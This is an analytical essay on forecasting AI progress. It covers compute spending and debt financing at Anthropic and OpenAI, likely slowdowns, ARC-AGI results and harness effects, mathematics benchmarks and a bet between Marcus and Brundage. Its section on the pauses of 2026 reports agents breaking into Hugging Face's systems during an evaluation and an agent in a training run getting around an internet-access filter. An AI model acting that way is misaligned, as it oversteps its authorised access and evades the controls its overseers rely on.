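Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If these rates held for two more years, Anthropic would be spending $640 billion a year and OpenAI $450 billion.

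Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and Reuters, citing a source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July. To cover $640 billion of compute in 2028, its revenue would have to roughly triple every year. That is slower than its recent growth, which was about tenfold per year after it reached $1 billion, according to Epoch AI, and about sevenfold per year after July 2025. But growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and two companies would together need to earn over a trillion dollars a year just to pay for their compute.

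#### Borrowing against future revenue

Companies can borrow the money to expand their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

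Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the rest. At an average rate of about 6%, repaying the whole loan over five years would cost about $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's revenue when it announced the programme, but only about a sixth by May 2026.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the case supports that for the next year or two. It gives less reason for confidence about a downturn, because Broadcom and Google profit from the expansion they guarantee. One disappointing year could both reduce their sales and make them pay someone else's debts. The biggest cloud companies also have less room to increase spending than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would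 then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

### A slowdown from 2027 or later

For now, the leading laboratories can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will rise from 20% to 80% in just under five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the latest figure for new capacity, the same rise will take about three years.

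After that, the laboratories can't grow faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of the world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Some forecasters expect that, but their compute forecast then depends on AI already being close to transformative.

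In the discussion of his scaling series, Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", partly because RL can no longer be scaled up cheaply. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the change between 2027 and 2029 and forecasts that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly. That would reduce fivefold annual growth to between 1.5- and 1.7-fold, about what cheaper hardware would provide if budgets stopped rising.

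Such a slowdown would barely affect forecasts with low compute thresholds, but it would add many years to those with high ones. Suppose developers reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. If AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP, reaching it would take one more year at fivefold annual growth and four at 1.5-fold growth. If AGI needs 10³² FLOP, reaching it would take four years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

The evidence for a slowdown is stronger after 2028 than in 2027. Sites already under construction will keep adding capacity, lenders are still willing, and the laboratories do not yet use most of the world's chips. Even if spending slowed, compute would keep growing for a time, because a company that buys the same value of chips every year still adds to its stock, and each year's chips are better.

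### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop training while they still have chips, power and money. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused, for two weeks, the RL training it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

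In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

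Nobody could have predicted these decisions from trends in chips or electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to leave its trend, but the probability of either can't be estimated from past growth in compute. Politics could slow growth or speed it up. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, while President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to slow down.

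The pauses had little effect on the supply of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, when it paused some of its training. A pause of a few weeks pushes a forecast date back by about as long. During a year-long pause, companies that kept buying chips would build up far more compute than they had used in any earlier training run. The first models trained afterwards could then improve unusually fast, and a forecaster might mistake that catching up for a new, faster trend.

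## Whether the gains extend to unfamiliar tasks

More compute leads to AGI only if the resulting models can handle tasks that nobody prepared them for. Most benchmarks test this badly, because developers train on similar questions. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found material from many of them in models' training data. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to avoid this problem, based on his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it.

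### What each version tests

ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of grid puzzles like the earlier mirror-and-recolour example. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't pass by recalling answers. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, an early version of o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% using a great deal of compute. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, although they were far larger than those of 2019.

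ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, keeping the grids but requiring several steps of reasoning. For example, a small key in one corner might show that shapes with one hole turn red and those with two turn blue, so the solver has to read the key as an instruction. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while pure LLMs scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits.

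ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. In one public game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by experiment which object moves, what the guards do and where to go. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

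The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the median for the people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human median.

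The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games describes a group, not a typical person. About ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Its table adds up to 145 complete solutions, or 42%, and in one game only 2 of 14 people succeeded. The private games used for official scores are harder. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%.

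### The scores since 2025

On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored about 3% in spring 2025. The best entry in that year's contest, which limited teams' computing power, reached 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4% for Anthropic's model in July 2026, 16 months after the benchmark's launch. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 95% for its own GPT-6 Astra.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. All these scores are for the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models:

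| Model | Reported | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A model that finished every level using five times as many actions as a human would have scored 4%. Slowness alone therefore doesn't explain the scores of the March 2026 models, which finished very little.

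EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two results for Astra in late October.

### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. For ARC-AGI-3, it turns each frame of the game into text, carries out the model's move, and controls how much of the game's history the model receives on the next turn.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes but discards its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 complete frames. Some levels take people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished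 it.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features a company built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the record gets too long. When OpenAI made similar changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score came from the harder private games.

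ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness matters at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did much better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, the adapter should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from better access to the game's history. Astra could work out the rules, but it often needed help keeping track of what it had learned.

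The 62.7% figure is the right one to compare with earlier models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. But 99.9% is the better guide to what OpenAI's whole system can do. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any API user can switch on, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. This distinction is justified because one harness, which researchers had developed on a few public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

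The low scores in March may also have reflected the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relations. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole rise from 0.5% to better reasoning.

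### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI arrived, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. The games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

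ARC Prize had described the games more ambitiously before Astra beat them. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote that they make "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents", namely novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The two positions are compatible, since a job can make these demands and many others. But if failure on the games was evidence that models couldn't meet these demands, success must be some evidence that they can.

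Some definitions of AGI consider cost, and one that requires machines to be cheaper than people would exclude Astra's performance for now. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### A wall that fell

People who expect scaling to be enough see this as another obstacle that sceptics named and that soon disappeared. ARC Prize had said that its puzzles revealed gaps that "scaling up" alone doesn't close. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's report on that year's contest, predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would need new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. It also predicted that AI would keep using more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

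Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes show how it did this. As it played, it invented a compact notation and used it to record the position of each object, the effect of each control and the next few moves. A language model thus built the kind of world model that LeCun says AI needs, at least for a small grid.

Gary Marcus took the notes as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody knows yet. He expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

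### Training towards the test

The other reading is that developers prepared their models for this kind of task, and there is some evidence that this happened with the older versions. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to cells in ARC puzzles by the right colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, whether or not Google intended this.

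Keeping the test puzzles secret offers limited protection, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program, and train it on the successful reasoning. The secret puzzles then resemble ones the model has practised. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how far specialised training can go. Its model had just 75 million parameters, was trained only on ARC puzzles, and can't write a sentence. Training it and producing its answers took about four hours on one chip. But the model scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so such training doesn't easily explain Opus 5's 90% on that test.

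The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, deliberately giving the private games different rules. It also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. These steps make copying the public games less useful, but a developer could still train on thousands of new games in the same format.

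Opus 5 is the most informative case, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and on Witness it only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

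Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, though the Witness results aren't enough to determine what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. He's right that one game proves little, but the smaller gain across all of Witness is better evidence that part of the improvement was specific to ARC-AGI-3.

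These systems also differ from the models that failed ARC-AGI-1 in more than size. Developers added RL and long reasoning, and the Provider Adapter added better memory. The ARC results are therefore evidence against the claim that more pretraining is enough, but they support the broader claim that the current line of research, with its regular additions, can overcome obstacles that looked fundamental.

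### How to tell the readings apart

*Witness* (2026) trains language models with RL on games with hidden rules, then tests them separately on unseen combinations of those rules and on rules absent from training. This comparison is useful because a model that has learned how to investigate should do reasonably well on both, while one that has memorised many rules should do much better on the combinations.

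Developers could settle more of the question by training two copies of a model, leaving all game-like tasks out of one copy's training, and comparing the scores. If the copy trained without those tasks still did well, its ability must have come from elsewhere. No developer has published such a comparison for a leading model.

Outsiders can check whether models have become good at unfamiliar problems in general by looking at their scores when a new test is released. If they have, they should start well. So far, models have started near the bottom each time, then improved quickly. This looks like the result of preparing models for each test, but test designers look for tasks that current models fail, which guarantees a low starting score. A fairer test would use tasks chosen without checking them against any model.

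The gains most likely come from both a general skill and practice on similar games. RL on many kinds of tasks seems to have taught models how to discover the rules of small, closed worlds. The evidence doesn't yet show how far that skill extends to large worlds where nothing tells the player they have advanced.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid one difficulty with benchmarks, because no training set can contain an answer that nobody has found. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, that every suitable network has a set of loops that uses each connection exactly twice. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

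Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a result is important, which takes longer. A list of successes doesn't show how often the model fails, or which problems it can't approach at all.

Scores on mathematics benchmarks have risen just as sharply. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, though Epoch AI holds some back.

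These results are very hard to explain as recall, because the proofs are new. But developers can check answers more easily in mathematics than in any other subject, so they have trained models on it more than on almost anything else. Even a new mathematical problem can therefore involve a familiar kind of work.

Evidence in this area goes out of date quickly. One example is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. When they changed the names and numbers in school mathematics questions, many models' scores fell. Scores fell further when they added irrelevant details. For example, one question mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. On questions with irrelevant details, OpenAI's o1-preview lost about 17 percentage points, and one small model lost more than 65.

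This was good evidence that the models of 2024 were fragile, though critics often cite it as proof that LLMs don't reason. Models that prove new theorems have clearly overcome the worst of that fragility, but not all of it, since Hassabis still complained in 2026 that models can fail an easy question when it is reworded.

### Open-ended research

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested work that is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

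Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have since been released. But the study used new questions, let the agents choose their own approach, and had experts judge the results. The agents failed where no program could check their progress. In November, METR similarly found that none of the evaluations its agents designed was useful.

The ARC Prize Foundation had argued in March that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers its knowledge and a program can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Astra's success weakens the case for the knowledge requirement, because the games are designed to exclude anything a player could have read about. It doesn't weaken the case for the other requirement, because the games signal when a player has completed a level, which open-ended research does not do.

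### An uneven profile

The ten-ability score by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), shows the unevenness directly. Each ability counts for up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
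| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but the score for storing memories stayed at zero. A system could reach 90 points by improving in other areas and still be unable to learn anything lasting from its work. The weights are also a matter of judgement, since an employer might accept a slow assistant but not one who forgot each day's work.

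GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the profile is old for this field. The games suggest that Astra would do better on reasoning. They are a much weaker test of long-term memory, because a player only has to carry lessons from one level to the next.

### Where the gap is still wide

Astra's parameters didn't change as it played. The adapter saved Astra's reasoning and summaries, which was enough for a game that takes a person about eight minutes. A working month is over 1,200 times longer. Such notes might still be enough for work of that length, but nobody has yet shown a leading model improving over months in one job.

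On ARC-AGI-3, AI now learns from fewer actions than people do, but the score counts only actions inside the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account prior knowledge and experience, and Astra had far more of both than any human tester.

The contrast is clearer outside games. The Transformer writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida. Waymo's 200 million miles would take about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, or over 130,000 times as long. This exaggerates the gap, because the company keeps driving after its cars are competent, and a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move. Even a hundredfold gap would matter for any job in which practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. Robotics has the same problem, since V-JEPA 2 used a million hours of video.

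Transformer also notes that leading LLMs are getting better at breaking large goals into steps but often aren't reliable on long tasks. METR's 80% time horizons are several times shorter than its 50% horizons, which shows the same weakness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this kind of reliability, because a player can reset a level after a mistake, unlike an accountant who has sent a payment to the wrong company.

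### A bet that resolves in 2027

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

The tasks are to:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
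- read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- write engaging biographies without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
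- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries have to come with little or no human involvement.

The bet is still open. Astra's ARC scores strengthen Brundage's case on video games, as does GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a Slay the Spire 2 daily challenge, which OpenAI cites. The game was released after the model's training data ended, although that data could have included plenty about the original game. The Lean proofs strengthen his case on formalisation, but the bet requires AI to handle arbitrary proofs written by other people.

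Marcus has the better position because Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks, even if it does the other seven perfectly. The stakes also favour Marcus. At ten to one, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Brundage's best hope may be the scientific discovery, given the recent results in mathematics. But several other tasks require AI to work reliably on almost any film, game or proof, which a few impressive demonstrations won't establish.
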